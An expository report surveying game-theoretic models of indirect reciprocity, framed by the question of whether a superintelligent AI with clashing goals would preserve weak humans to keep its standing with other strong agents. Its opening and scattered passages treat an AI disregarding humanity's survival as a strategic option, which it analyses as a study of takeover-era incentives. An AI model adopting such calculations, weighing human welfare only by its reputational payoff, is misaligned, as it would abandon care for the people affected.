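# Indirect reciprocity and whether helping the weak earns standing with strong agents

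## What is indirect reciprocity, and why is help to the weak a special case?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. An agent helps one party, and others who saw or heard of it later help that agent. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term and thought that moral systems grew out of it, with everyone in a group continually assessing everyone else. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) turned his idea into a mathematical model of how people could come to help strangers they will never meet again.

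The idea has since entered the debate about whether an AI so strong that it neither needs nor fears humans might still treat them well because other strong agents are watching, or may one day look into its past. The online essay *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that even a superintelligent AI whose goals clash with human ones could have selfish reasons to preserve humanity, provided it sees a real chance that observers will turn up later. These could be intelligent aliens, the aliens' own AIs, or whoever is running the world, if it is a simulation. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises the AI to sustain the conditions humanity needs to survive, as a signal to partners it may want later. A reader replying to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a similar plea on the forum LessWrong, took the part of the AI and asked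 why other AIs would trust it any less for not preserving humanity.

It's a fair question, and the answer depends on how observers turn conduct into reputation.

### Two ways for a favour to come back

Suppose Ana helps her neighbour Ben carry a wardrobe upstairs. If Ben helps Ana move house a month later, that is direct reciprocity. If instead Chloe, who saw Ana helping, lends her a van, that is indirect reciprocity. Chloe's help doesn't depend on Ben, who may have left the city by then. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reduces the sequence to two steps: A observes B helping C, and then A helps B.

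Direct reciprocity only works between agents who are likely to meet again. Indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a much larger group, but its members have to hear who helped whom.

### The donation game

Theorists study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. Two members of a population meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself, where *b* is greater than *c*. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. The recipient makes no decision (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021, *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*). In a single game the donor does best to refuse, but a population of refusers ends up worse off than a population of helpers.

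Observers change the donor's incentives because they see or hear of the donor's choice and update the donor's reputation. In the simplest models, a reputation is a label, either good or bad. In some models, all observers share one opinion of each agent (public reputations). In others, each observer keeps a private opinion, and observers may disagree.

Indirect reciprocity involves two rules, which Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) define separately in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. An assessment rule turns what an observer saw into a new reputation for the donor. An action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the reputations the donor knows. Chloe applied an assessment rule on the landing, when she decided that Ana was a decent sort, and an action rule when Ana rang about the van.

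Assessment rules differ in how much information they use:

- A first-order rule uses only the donor's act. Help earns one label and refusal another, whoever the recipient was.
- A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, so refusing a known freeloader can count differently from refusing Ben.
- A third-order rule adds the reputation that the donor had before acting. The same good deed may then restore one agent's name and do nothing for another's.

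With only two reputation labels and no element of chance, there are 4 possible first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules. Theorists studied the higher-order rules because, under a first-order rule, refusing to help a freeloader damages the refuser's own reputation, even though such refusals are needed to keep freeloaders out. A rule that also depends on the recipient's reputation can leave the refuser's reputation intact.

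### How much do observers have to know?

In the main simulations of Nowak and Sigmund, every player starts with a score of zero, gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal. Players then help only those whose score reaches some threshold. For the algebra they cut this down to two labels, with a player's label depending only on its last act as donor. They compare defectors, who never help, with discriminators, who refuse a partner they know to be bad and help everyone else. A discriminator knows a given partner's label with probability *q*. Cooperation can be stable only if

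*q* > *c*/*b*.

In a population of discriminators in good standing, a single player who refuses to help saves *c* but carries a bad label until its next turn as donor. Each turn is equally likely to put a player in either role, so in a long game the refuser will be a recipient once, on average, before then. The partner on that turn knows about the refusal with probability *q* and, if so, withholds *b*. The expected loss is therefore *qb*, and refusing leaves the player worse off whenever *qb* exceeds *c*, which is the condition above.

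If *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/5, so a selfish agent helps only if the chance that a partner knows the record is above 20%. If half of all partners know it, refusing saves 1 and loses 2.5 on average. If only one in ten knows it, refusing saves 1 and loses 0.5 on average, so the agent refuses.

The threshold applies to long games. For shorter ones, Nowak and Sigmund add a second condition: the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With the same *b* and *c*, that is 1.5 rounds when everyone knows every label, about 2.3 when *q* is one half, and 9 when *q* is one quarter. When *q* is exactly one fifth, no number of rounds is enough. They also note that their first condition closely matches Hamilton's rule in biology, with acquaintance in place of relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, animals evolve to help kin when relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*.

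Members of larger groups know less about one another. In one set of their simulations, about ten bystanders saw each act, whatever the size of the population, and *b* was ten times *c*. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the total in populations of 20, 47% in populations of 50 and 18% in populations of 100.

People behave at least roughly as the model predicts. Milinski describes an experiment he and Claus Wedekind ran with eight groups of ten Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms and knew that nobody they helped could return the favor. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the receiver 4, and donors could see every earlier choice the receiver had made. In seven of the eight groups, students who received money had better records on average than those who got nothing. However, every student played donor as often as receiver, and this balance is missing when the recipient is weak.

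### Unable to repay, and unable to help anyone

In the donation game, no recipient ever repays its donor, just as Ben never repaid Ana. Nowak and Sigmund deliberately made the chance of a second meeting negligible. So if a strong agent gains nothing by helping the weak, the reason is not that the weak cannot repay.

But Ben can still help other people. In his new city he will help people move or refuse to, and his new neighbours will form an opinion of him. If Ana had instead spent the afternoon nursing a pigeon with a broken wing, she would have helped an animal that could never do anyone a favour. In this report, an agent is weak if, like the pigeon, it can receive help but cannot give any that others value, and cannot retaliate. An agent is strong if it can help, harm or ignore a weak one without fear of its response.

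A weak agent cannot build a reputation by helping. In these models reputation comes from what an agent does as donor, and receiving help leaves it unchanged. An agent that never gets to be a donor keeps whatever label observers gave it at the start, and that label carries no information about its conduct. If observers do treat it as a donor, its score drops after every failure to help, whether it was unwilling or unable. None of the three orders of assessment rule takes into account what the recipient is able to do. Nowak and Sigmund touch on this problem when they note that some individuals will be in a position to help more often than others, and that in a short game a player may never be a donor. In their model this is bad luck, because everyone has an even chance of being donor in each round, whereas a weak agent can never be one.

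The other, more important consequence is that observers have no stake in whether a weak agent is helped. Among ordinary players, an observer has something at stake when a donor refuses a recipient in good standing, because either one may be the observer's own donor next time. Nowak and Sigmund accordingly describe cooperation as flowing towards the "valuable" members of a community, those likely to help others in turn. A weak agent isn't valuable in this sense, so observers can expect just as much help as before if it goes unhelped.

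Observers may have another kind of stake in the act if it is evidence about the donor. Chloe may think that someone who nurses pigeons will also help carry a wardrobe. *Epistle to the Successor* relies on a similar inference, which requires that agents that are good to the weak also be more reliable with their equals. That seems plausible among humans but is much less obvious for AIs, which is why the LessWrong reader's question has force. An AI could keep every bargain with its peers while doing nothing for creatures that have no bargains to offer, and peers who understood this would have no reason to avoid it.

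Mathematical models of indirect reciprocity mostly take the observers' rule as given. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, work out exactly when a population's rules can resist invasion if reputations are public. The invaders they consider act differently from everyone else but assess others in the same way, since no individual can change a reputation system that the whole population shares. A result of this type can show that donors will comply with a rule of helping the weak, but not why observers would have that rule in the first place.

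### Three conditions

Their result still helps to show what the argument about a strong AI needs. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, helping is a donor's best choice in a given situation when

(chance of a good label after helping − chance of a good label after refusing) × (long-run value of a good label) > *c*.

For a second-order rule, in a population that helps the good and refuses the bad, the long-run value of a good label is *b*. The model assumes that everyone learns of every act. Where news spreads less well, a rough adjustment is to multiply the left-hand side by *q*, as in the older condition. The formula does not include the recipient's ability to repay. It does include three other quantities, and if any of them is zero, an agent that helps a weak one only loses by it.

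Indirect reciprocity requires observers to learn what the helper did and connect it with the right agent. Milinski reports an experiment in which players in groups of six paid into a common pool under one of two pseudonyms. They kept one of these pseudonyms in a later game where a good reputation earned money, and they contributed much more under that one. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models a similar contrast, in which public acts always affect reputation and private ones only occasionally do.

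**The observers' rule credits help to the weak.** A selfish agent's incentive to help depends on how much more often helping earns a good label than refusing does. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, if helping a weak agent always earns a good label and refusing always earns a bad one, *q* has to exceed 0.2, as before. If those who refuse still keep a good label half the time, *q* has to exceed 0.4. If they always keep it, a selfish agent has no reason to help, however widely its choice is known.

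**The helper wants something from the observers.** In another experiment that Milinski describes, players alternated between paying into a common pool and a game in which they could reward one another for having paid. Contributions stayed high until the experimenters announced that there would be no more rounds of the rewarding game, and then they collapsed. An AI that expected never to need anything from an equal would be in the same position from the start. *Epistle to the Successor* acknowledges this, since its advice about future partners makes an exception for an AI that is certain of its future hegemony.

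## Which assessment rules reward help to someone who can never help others?

Whether helping a weak agent earns good standing depends on the assessment rule and on the label that observers give that agent. The four rules that theorists have studied most differ only in how observers judge what a donor does to a recipient in bad standing.

Image scoring, from the original model by Nowak and Sigmund, is a first-order rule, while simple standing, stern judging and shunning are second-order. Under simple standing, observers don't penalize a donor for refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation. Under stern judging, they expect the donor to refuse such a recipient and lower the donor's reputation if it helps. Under shunning, they lower the donor's reputation whether it helps such a recipient or refuses.

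| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

### What a donor gains by helping

A good label counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. A donor's gain from helping is the label it gets for helping minus the label it gets for refusing. The gain from helping a good recipient is 1 under all four rules (1 − 0). The gain from helping a bad recipient is 1 under image scoring (1 − 0), 0 under simple standing (1 − 1) and shunning (0 − 0), and −1 under stern judging (0 − 1).

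By the condition in the previous section, helping pays when

gain × *V* > *c*,

where *V* is the future value of good standing. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, explain why *V* equals *b* under second-order rules: a label lasts only until its holder's next turn as donor.

If *V* = 4 and *c* = 1, a donor that helps a good recipient ends up 4 − 1 = 3 better off than if it had refused. If the recipient is bad, the donor is still 3 better off under image scoring, but 1 worse off under simple standing or shunning. Under stern judging it is 5 worse off, because it loses 1 by helping and misses out on the good label, worth 4, it would have got by refusing.

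The gap between −1 and −5 matters if a strong agent cares somewhat about the weak. An agent willing to lose 2 out of kindness alone would help a bad recipient under simple standing but refuse under stern judging, where its concern for its reputation outweighs its kindness.

Occasional mistakes by observers don't change much here, as long as everyone makes the same ones. Glynatsi and colleagues let observers assign the wrong label with probability *μ*, which multiplies every gain by 1 − 2*μ*. If one assessment in ten is wrong, helping a good recipient is still worth 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2. This net gain falls to zero only when *μ* reaches 37.5%.

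If observers consider a weak agent good, helping it earns as much standing as helping anyone else, but if they consider it bad, helping it earns standing only under image scoring.

### How do observers label a weak agent?

Observers could treat a pigeon as good by default. Milinski describes an early model by the economist Robert Sugden in which everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help a recipient in good standing. The pigeon would then keep its good label, and anyone who nursed it would come out 3 ahead under any of the four rules.

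Observers could also treat inability to help as refusal. Under image scoring and shunning, a weak agent would then lose its good label on its first turn as donor and never regain it. Under simple standing and stern judging, it would regain the label whenever the agent it failed to help was bad, because the failure would look like justified defection. If nine in ten recipients are good, the weak agent would be in good standing about a tenth of the time. Its record would look the same as that of a defector who never helps, and donors would refuse to help it for the same reason.

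The third possibility is that observers excuse the weak agent because they know it couldn't have helped. That alone doesn't determine how they judge a donor. If they ignore the weak agent's failures to help, it keeps the label it started with, which is the same as treating it as good by default. If they instead give it a separate label, neither good nor bad, each rule needs two more entries, one for a donor that helps an excused agent and one for a donor that refuses.

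Theorists have studied a similar case, in which nobody knows the recipient's reputation. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) distinguishes "suspicious" from "trustful" rules. Under a suspicious rule, helping an unknown recipient earns a good label and refusing earns a bad one, so the gain is 1. Under a trustful rule, the donor gets a good label either way, so the gain is 0. Observers could also decline to judge. Under the "Staying" rule proposed in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017), a donor that meets a bad recipient keeps its previous label. If donors that met excused agents also kept their labels, the gain would again be 0.

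So excusing a weak agent doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to help it, because observers may also excuse a donor who refuses. If *V* = 4, *c* = 1 and helping always earns a good label, a donor does better by helping as long as refusing leads to a bad label more than a quarter of the time.

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) extends the theory to rules that update the recipient's label as well as the donor's. Such a rule could, for example, give a weak agent a good label after a respected donor helped it. Later donors would then meet a recipient labelled good, even though it had never helped anyone.

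### Why image scoring does not last

Of the four rules, only image scoring rewards helping a weak agent regardless of that agent's label, but this also makes the rule unstable.

*Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Leimar and Hammerstein, 2001) starts from two seemingly conflicting results. Image-scoring strategies had done best in simulations of small groups, but mathematical analysis showed that using them wasn't in an individual's interest, because a discriminator damages its own score whenever it refuses a freeloader.

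With the numbers above, a discriminator that refuses a bad recipient saves 1 and loses 4. A player that helps everybody is therefore 3 better off each time it meets a bad recipient, so these players spread. But once most players help everybody, defectors get help too and can spread in turn.

The test used by Kim and Murase shows why no choice of numbers gets around this. For discriminators to be stable, helping a good recipient has to pay and helping a bad one must not:

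- (gain towards a good recipient) × *V* > *c*
- (gain towards a bad recipient) × *V* < *c*

Under image scoring both gains are 1, so *V* would have to be both larger and smaller than *c*. If *V* equals *c*, donors don't care whom they help. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) make the same objection in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, arguing that a player never has a strict reason to help some partners and not others, because a partner's image doesn't affect the player's own future.

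The flaw does no harm as long as every player is good, because discriminators then have nobody to refuse. In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) added errors to the model and found that image scoring could no longer support cooperation, whereas a standing strategy could. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) still gives this as the accepted view and mentions failures to carry out intended help as one kind of error. A weak agent resembles a player that makes this error every time. If observers hold its failures against it, discriminators will always have someone to refuse, even when nobody makes mistakes.

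The second condition applies beyond image scoring, to any second-order rule with two public labels under which discriminators are stable. Under every such rule, the reputation a donor gains by helping a bad recipient must be worth less than what the donor gives up by helping. So if observers put weak agents in the same category as defectors, a selfish agent will lose more than it gains by helping them under any of these rules. For such help to be worthwhile, observers would have to treat the weak as good or give them a separate label.

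Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tries to rescue something close to image scoring by letting donors pick any member of their group to help, or nobody, instead of assigning them a recipient at random. Cooperation then comes close to its maximum, because a donor can pass over a defector and help someone else without damaging its own score. A donor still gets full credit for helping a weak agent, but it could get the same credit by giving up just as much to help anyone else in the group, so it gains nothing extra by choosing the weak agent.

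Clark and colleagues replace the label with a count of how often a player has defected. Two partners cooperate only if both counts are below a threshold, so nobody needs to know about anyone's past partners. In their game, both partners choose at the same time, and cooperation lasts only if cooperating lowers a player's payoff considerably more when its partner defects than when its partner cooperates. In one example, the loss is 0.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 against a defector, on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player. Cooperating with a partner that cannot contribute always brings the larger loss. That partner's count would also pass the threshold before long, and after that nobody would cooperate with it. In the donation game, where the loss from helping doesn't depend on what the other player does, simple counts like these cannot sustain cooperation.

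### The leading eight

The theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa combined every third-order assessment rule with every action rule, which gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, and searched for those that keep cooperation high and resist invasion when reputations are public. They found eight, known as the leading eight.

Glynatsi and colleagues list four principles that the eight share. A good donor helps good recipients and stays good by doing so. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good. A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

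Simple standing and stern judging are both on the list. Image scoring and shunning are not, because under either rule a good donor loses its good label by refusing to help a bad recipient. Under shunning, a donor in effect takes on the recipient's label. Glynatsi and colleagues' formula for the share of agents in good standing gives one half for shunning, however rare mistakes are. In such a population, every donor that met a weak agent with a bad label would get a bad label too.

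The eight rules differ mainly in how they judge a donor's treatment of bad recipients. The next table shows what a donor gains by helping a bad recipient instead of refusing, calculated from the assessments that Glynatsi and colleagues list. These are third-order rules, so the gain can depend on the donor's own label.

| Rule | Gain for a good donor that helps a bad recipient | Gain for a bad donor that helps a bad recipient |
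|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | 0 | +1 |
| L2 (consistent standing) | −1 | +1 |
| L3 (simple standing) | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 0 | −1 |
| L5 | −1 | 0 |
| L6 (stern judging) | −1 | −1 |
| L7 (staying) | 0 | 0 |
| L8 (judging) | −1 | 0 |

A good donor never gains standing by helping a bad recipient, and under four of the eight rules it loses its good label by doing so. The only positive entries are for a bad donor under L1 and L2. Under those two rules, a strong agent in bad standing could regain good standing by helping a weak one, even if the weak one was also in bad standing. This opening is narrow because the strong agent could also regain good standing by giving the same help to someone who already has it. Under L3 to L6, it could do so without helping anyone, by refusing a bad recipient.

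Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, found the same pattern without public reputations. Each individual in their model judges for itself, and invaders may use a different assessment rule from the population's. They varied the ratio of benefit to cost from 1.2 to 3. In every stable strategy, observers always count refusing a good recipient as bad, and good individuals never help bad ones. The model does assume, however, that observers see every act correctly, and this assumption matters a great deal.

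There is some reason to expect stern judging to do especially well among the leading eight. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, modelled selection both within and between groups, and stern judging emerged. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since it judges every act of help or refusal as clearly right or clearly wrong. The rule protects a weak agent in good standing, because any donor that refuses to help it becomes bad. Few rules would be worse for a weak agent labelled bad, because any donor that helps it also becomes bad, whatever the donor's own standing.

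### When observers disagree

The results so far assume that observers agree. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models observers who hold their own opinions and can misread what they see. Under these conditions, most of the leading eight were no longer stable. Even when one did evolve, cooperation could fall considerably if mistakes were common.

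One disagreement about reputation leads to more. Suppose Dan misreads what happened on the stairs and decides that Ana refused to carry the wardrobe, while everyone else still thinks well of her. When Chloe lends Ana her van, Dan sees Chloe helping someone he considers bad. If he uses stern judging, he now thinks badly of Chloe, and then of whoever helps Chloe. If he uses simple standing, he doesn't think less of Chloe. But he will still refuse to help Ana, and the others will think less of him for it.

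*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares how quickly the leading eight recover from a single disagreement. The speed depends mainly on the label a good donor gets for helping a bad recipient. That label also matters to a weak agent that is labelled bad. Dan's case suggests that private opinions count against rules like stern judging, which label a donor bad for helping a bad recipient. If more lenient rules replace those rules, a strong agent that helps such a recipient still loses, but only 1 instead of 5.

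In 2021, Schmid and colleagues used simulations to measure how far mistakes spread. The population of 90 had equal numbers of L1 players, unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors, and observers misread 5% of acts. The L1 players considered one another bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate.

Observers may also disagree about the weak agent. Let *p* be the share of observers who consider it good, and suppose that each observer later helps or refuses the donor according to their own opinion. The average gain from helping the weak agent is *p* under simple standing and shunning, and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 under stern judging. With *V* = 4 and *c* = 1, helping leaves the donor better off under the first two rules if more than 25% of observers consider the weak agent good, and under stern judging if more than 62.5% do. The threshold is higher under stern judging because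 observers who think badly of the weak agent will punish anyone who helps it.

It may be easier to agree on who is weak than on who is good. Clark and colleagues argue that under standing rules, an observer needs to know a player's past partners, those partners' partners, and so on without end. But an observer can see that an agent is weak without knowing its history. If observers had a fixed convention for visibly weak agents, they would have less to disagree about.

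Without such a convention, observers who are lenient on their own initiative could do harm. Schmid and colleagues tried a version of L1 in which observers gave a good label 5% of the time when the rule prescribed a bad one. With the same rate of misreading as before, L1 players considered defectors good 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%, and considered one another bad slightly more often. The generous observers helped defectors and then thought less of those who didn't. An observer who decided alone that weak agents deserved help would presumably cause similar problems by condemning donors who followed the rule as everyone else understood it.

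A more promising remedy is to score reputations more finely. In 2023, Schmid and colleagues replaced the two labels with a scale, such as −5 to +5, on which each act raises or lowers the donor's score by one point. An agent counts as good if its score is zero or higher. Four of the leading eight then sustained cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts, because one mistake no longer ruined a good reputation.

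Unfortunately for the weak, one refusal doesn't ruin a good reputation either. A strong agent with a score of +5 could refuse five weak agents in a row, all in good standing, and still count as good. If it helped its equals in between, it could keep refusing the weak indefinitely.

Private opinions may help the weak in a different way, by letting players who help everyone survive. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, also found that cooperation becomes fragile when opinions are private, but in their simulations discriminators could coexist stably with these unconditional cooperators, who would help a weak agent whatever its label and whether or not they got credit for it.

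### Unseen acts and unknown recipients

In the previous section, missing information simply reduced the value of reputation, so helping was worthwhile only if *q* > *c*/*b*. Kim and Murase show that this result depends on what happens when information is missing.

In the first of the two models, when observers miss a donor's act, the donor keeps its old label. Missed acts don't affect whether cooperation is stable. If observers see only half of all acts, a good deed is half as likely to count, but the label it earns lasts twice as long on average, so the two effects cancel exactly.

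The cancellation holds only if observers are as likely to see help to the weak as any other act. Under that condition, it seems encouraging for a strong agent whose kindness often goes unnoticed. Suppose instead that observers see 80% of acts in general but only 10% of those that involve weak agents. A good label then lasts 1/0.8 = 1.25 turns and is worth 5 instead of 4, so a one-in-ten chance of earning it is worth 0.5. Helping lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, so a selfish agent would refuse.

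In their second model, the donor and the observers all know the recipient's reputation with probability *q*, and otherwise they all regard the recipient as unknown. Kim and Murase find that full cooperation can be stable only if donors help unknown recipients and always get a good label for it. Refusals must also lead to a bad label often enough that *qb* times the probability of that label exceeds *c*.

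Nakamura and Masuda reached a compatible result in 2011. When the donor and observer either both know the recipient's reputation or both don't, only the suspicious rules support cooperation. Trustful rules can also support it if donors and observers learn reputations independently, probably because an observer may then know the recipient's reputation when the donor doesn't. Donors lose that reason to help if the recipient is a weak agent whose reputation nobody knows.

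An unknown agent is thus much better off than a bad one, and the difference grows if donors can do more than refuse to help. Kim and Murase also allow costly punishment, in which a donor gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the recipient's. When reputations are often unknown, rules that prescribe punishing bad recipients keep cooperation stable over a wider range of conditions than rules that only prescribe refusing them help. Under a punishing rule, a weak agent with a bad label would be worse off than if everyone ignored it, and it could not retaliate.

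Stable cooperation in these models requires helping unknown recipients, but it doesn't follow that it requires helping the weak. The unknown recipients are ordinary players whose records happen to be out of view, as everyone's are some of the time. If donors refused to help them, cooperation would suffer across the whole population. Observers who can tell a pigeon from a stranger could keep requiring help for strangers and stop requiring it for the pigeon without being any worse off.

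## What do models predict when some agents can give little or nothing?

Strong agents save something if they are excused from helping the weak, but the saving is small if the weak are few. Suppose a fraction *w* of the population can never help anyone. In each round, every agent, strong or weak, is a recipient once, and its donor is a random member of the population. Every strong agent is also a donor once, with a random recipient. A recipient meets a strong donor with probability 1 − *w* and otherwise gets nothing.

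If the strong help everyone, each of them earns

(1 − *w*)*b* − *c*

per round. If they help only one another, each earns

(1 − *w*)(*b* − *c*).

The second amount is larger by *wc*, which each strong agent gives up per round to include the weak. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Share of weak agents | Strong agent's payoff if the strong help everyone | Strong agent's payoff if the strong help only one another | Weak agent's payoff if the strong help everyone |
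|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 90% | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When a fifth of the population is weak, including them lowers a strong agent's earnings by about 6%. If nobody helped, everyone would earn zero, so the strong are better off helping everyone than helping no one as long as fewer than 80% of agents are weak.

An agent that might become weak has more reason to favour the inclusive rule. If one agent in five will be weak and nobody knows which, the average payoff is 3.2 when the strong help everyone (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4) and 2.56 when they help only one another. An agent certain to stay strong doesn't need this insurance.

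Either rule can hold once it is in place. Suppose the strong help everyone and observers give a bad label to anyone who refuses a weak agent. A strong agent that refuses saves 1. On its next turn as recipient, it has an 80% chance of meeting a strong donor, who will now withhold 5, so it loses 4 on average. The strong would all gain if they stopped helping the weak together, but a strong agent that stops alone loses more than it saves. If observers instead ignore how the weak are treated, a lone helper gives up 1 each time and gets nothing back.

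Weak agents make reputation less effective because they cannot reward anyone. A strong agent keeps to the inclusive rule only if the chance *q* that a partner knows its record exceeds *c*/((1 − *w*)*b*), where *w* is the weak share of the population, *c* is the helper's loss and *b* is the recipient's gain. When *b* = 5*c*, this threshold is 20% with no weak agents, 25% when a fifth of the population is weak, and 40% when half is.

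These payoffs don't determine which of the two rules a population will adopt. The next section discusses the Provider-Recipient game, a model that deals with that question more directly.

Weakness can also be a matter of degree. If the weaker agents manage to help on a fraction *r* of their turns as donor, including them changes each strong agent's payoff by *w*(*rb* − *c*), which is a gain whenever *r* exceeds *c*/*b*. With the same numbers, the strong profit from including anyone who helps more than one time in five, so they can profit from including an agent that fails far more often than it succeeds.

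### Agents too young, ill or poor to help

Biologists call an agent a "phenotypic defector" if it would help but is too young, ill or poor to do so. *Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (Lotem, Fishman and Stone, 1999), a letter to *Nature*, introduced such agents to the discussion of indirect reciprocity a year after Nowak and Sigmund published their model. The presence of phenotypic defectors can help discriminators survive.

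When everyone can and will help, discriminators earn the same as unconditional helpers, so selection favours neither. Discriminators can then become rare by chance, which allows defectors to spread.

If some agents can never help, and observers use image scoring, those agents carry bad labels and discriminators refuse them. Suppose discriminators make up a share *d* of the strong, and the rest help everyone. Only discriminators pay attention to labels, so a good label brings its holder an extra (1 − *w*)*db* per round. A donor facing a weak agent has to pay *c* to earn that label. The cost and the reward are equal when

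*d* = *c*/((1 − *w*)*b*).

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.2, this share is 25%. If discriminators are rarer, they save more by refusing the weak than they lose from the resulting bad label, so they gain ground on unconditional helpers. If they are more common, the label loses them more than they save, and their share falls. Selection therefore keeps returning them to about a quarter of the strong, which it wouldn't do if everyone could help.

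This protects discriminators better than it protects cooperation. At exactly 25%, a defector earns 3 per round, the same as a discriminator or an unconditional helper. Defectors could gradually replace unconditional helpers by chance, and selection would not stop them.

Theorists disagreed on this question. Fishman, who co-wrote the *Nature* letter, returned to the question in *Indirect reciprocity among imperfect individuals* (2003), which models agents whose attempts to help sometimes fail. Panchanathan and Boyd, whose model with errors gave evidence against image scoring, pointed out in *A tale of two defectors* that a standing strategy needs information about intent. The same information would let observers distinguish an agent that cannot help from one that won't.

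Roberts simulated populations of 10,000 that included phenotypic defectors, by preventing 10% of individuals in each generation from helping, whatever their strategy. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 2. Without the restriction, image scoring with random partners led to cycles of cooperation and defection, and donors helped about 52% of the time on average. With it, the cycles settled down and cooperation levelled off at a moderately high rate. The population became a balance of unconditional helpers and discriminators, who helped anyone without a negative score. With his numbers, the formula above gives about 56% discriminators, which roughly fits such a balance, although his scoring differs slightly from the simple version.

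Still, no agent regarded the weak agents as good partners, but they got help because some donors helped everyone. In the example with 25% discriminators and no defectors, a weak agent received help in 60% of rounds, compared with 80% for an agent in good standing.

The weak fare worse if donors can choose their partners. Roberts found that partner choice raised cooperation to 96% when everyone could help. When 10% could not, cooperation fell to 81%, so able donors still helped about nine times in ten, but they looked for recipients with positive scores. In the simulations where everyone could help, those who received help had an average score of 0.92 under partner choice, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.13 when partners were random. A phenotypic defector drops to −1 on its first turn as donor, so choosy donors would nearly always pass it over.

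Differences in ability can also make helping the weak worthwhile. Lotem, Fishman and Stone (2003), in *From reciprocity to unconditional altruism through signalling benefits*, argue that unconditional help can evolve as a costly signal of the helper's quality. Agents that can help easily do so even for recipients that cannot reciprocate, because helping shows the helper's condition and attracts partners that can reciprocate.

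Suppose that a healthy animal loses 1 by helping and a sick one loses 4, and that an animal others take to be healthy gains 3 from the partners it attracts. Helping then brings a healthy animal a net gain of 2 and a sick one a net loss of 1, so only healthy animals help, and observers are right to infer that a helper is healthy. The recipient's reputation doesn't matter here, so a donor can show its strength by helping an agent with a bad reputation, as long as observers don't hold that help against it.

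Helping signals the donor's ability, though, so an AI whose strength everyone already knew would reveal nothing new by feeding a few billion humans. If its strength were in doubt, it could demonstrate it just as well with some other resource-intensive project. The signalling argument works best when a strong agent's strength is not yet known and helping the weak is a convenient way to show it.

### Poverty and bad reputations

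In the models so far, an agent either can help or cannot. Martinez-Vaquero (2023), in *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, models poverty as the rate at which intended help fails for lack of resources. He divides the population into two groups, each with its own failure rate. Observers see a failure as a refusal, so poorer agents more often look uncooperative.

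Tolerant members of either group judge everyone by the same rule, regardless of group. Intolerant members label everyone in the other group bad and refuse to help them. They also think badly of anyone who helps the other group and well of anyone who refuses. Martinez-Vaquero tests this model with each of the leading eight rules, with the benefit of helping set at twice its cost, to find when a few intolerant people can invade a tolerant group.

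Even complete tolerance does little to protect the poor. Suppose that a group making up a fraction *w* of the population can never help and that everyone else always can. Under L3 to L6, which include simple standing and stern judging, a poor agent is in good standing *w*/(1 + *w*) of the time, because some of its failures to help are judged to be justified defection. If the poor are 30% of the population, able donors help them in only 23% of their encounters. Under the other four rules, a donor in bad standing gets no credit for refusing a bad recipient, so a poor agent that loses its good standing never regains it. Able donors then stop helping the poor altogether, even though they have no prejudice against them as a group.

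Martinez-Vaquero also finds that the poor can end up favouring the rich. In one of his examples, a rich and intolerant majority makes up 70% of the population. His figures imply that the majority always succeeds when it tries to help and that the tolerant minority always fails. Under rules of the L3 to L6 type, members of the minority intend to help the majority about three times as often as they intend to help one another, even though the majority discriminates against them. This happens because the rich have earned good records by helping each other, while the poor have bad records because they couldn't help anyone.

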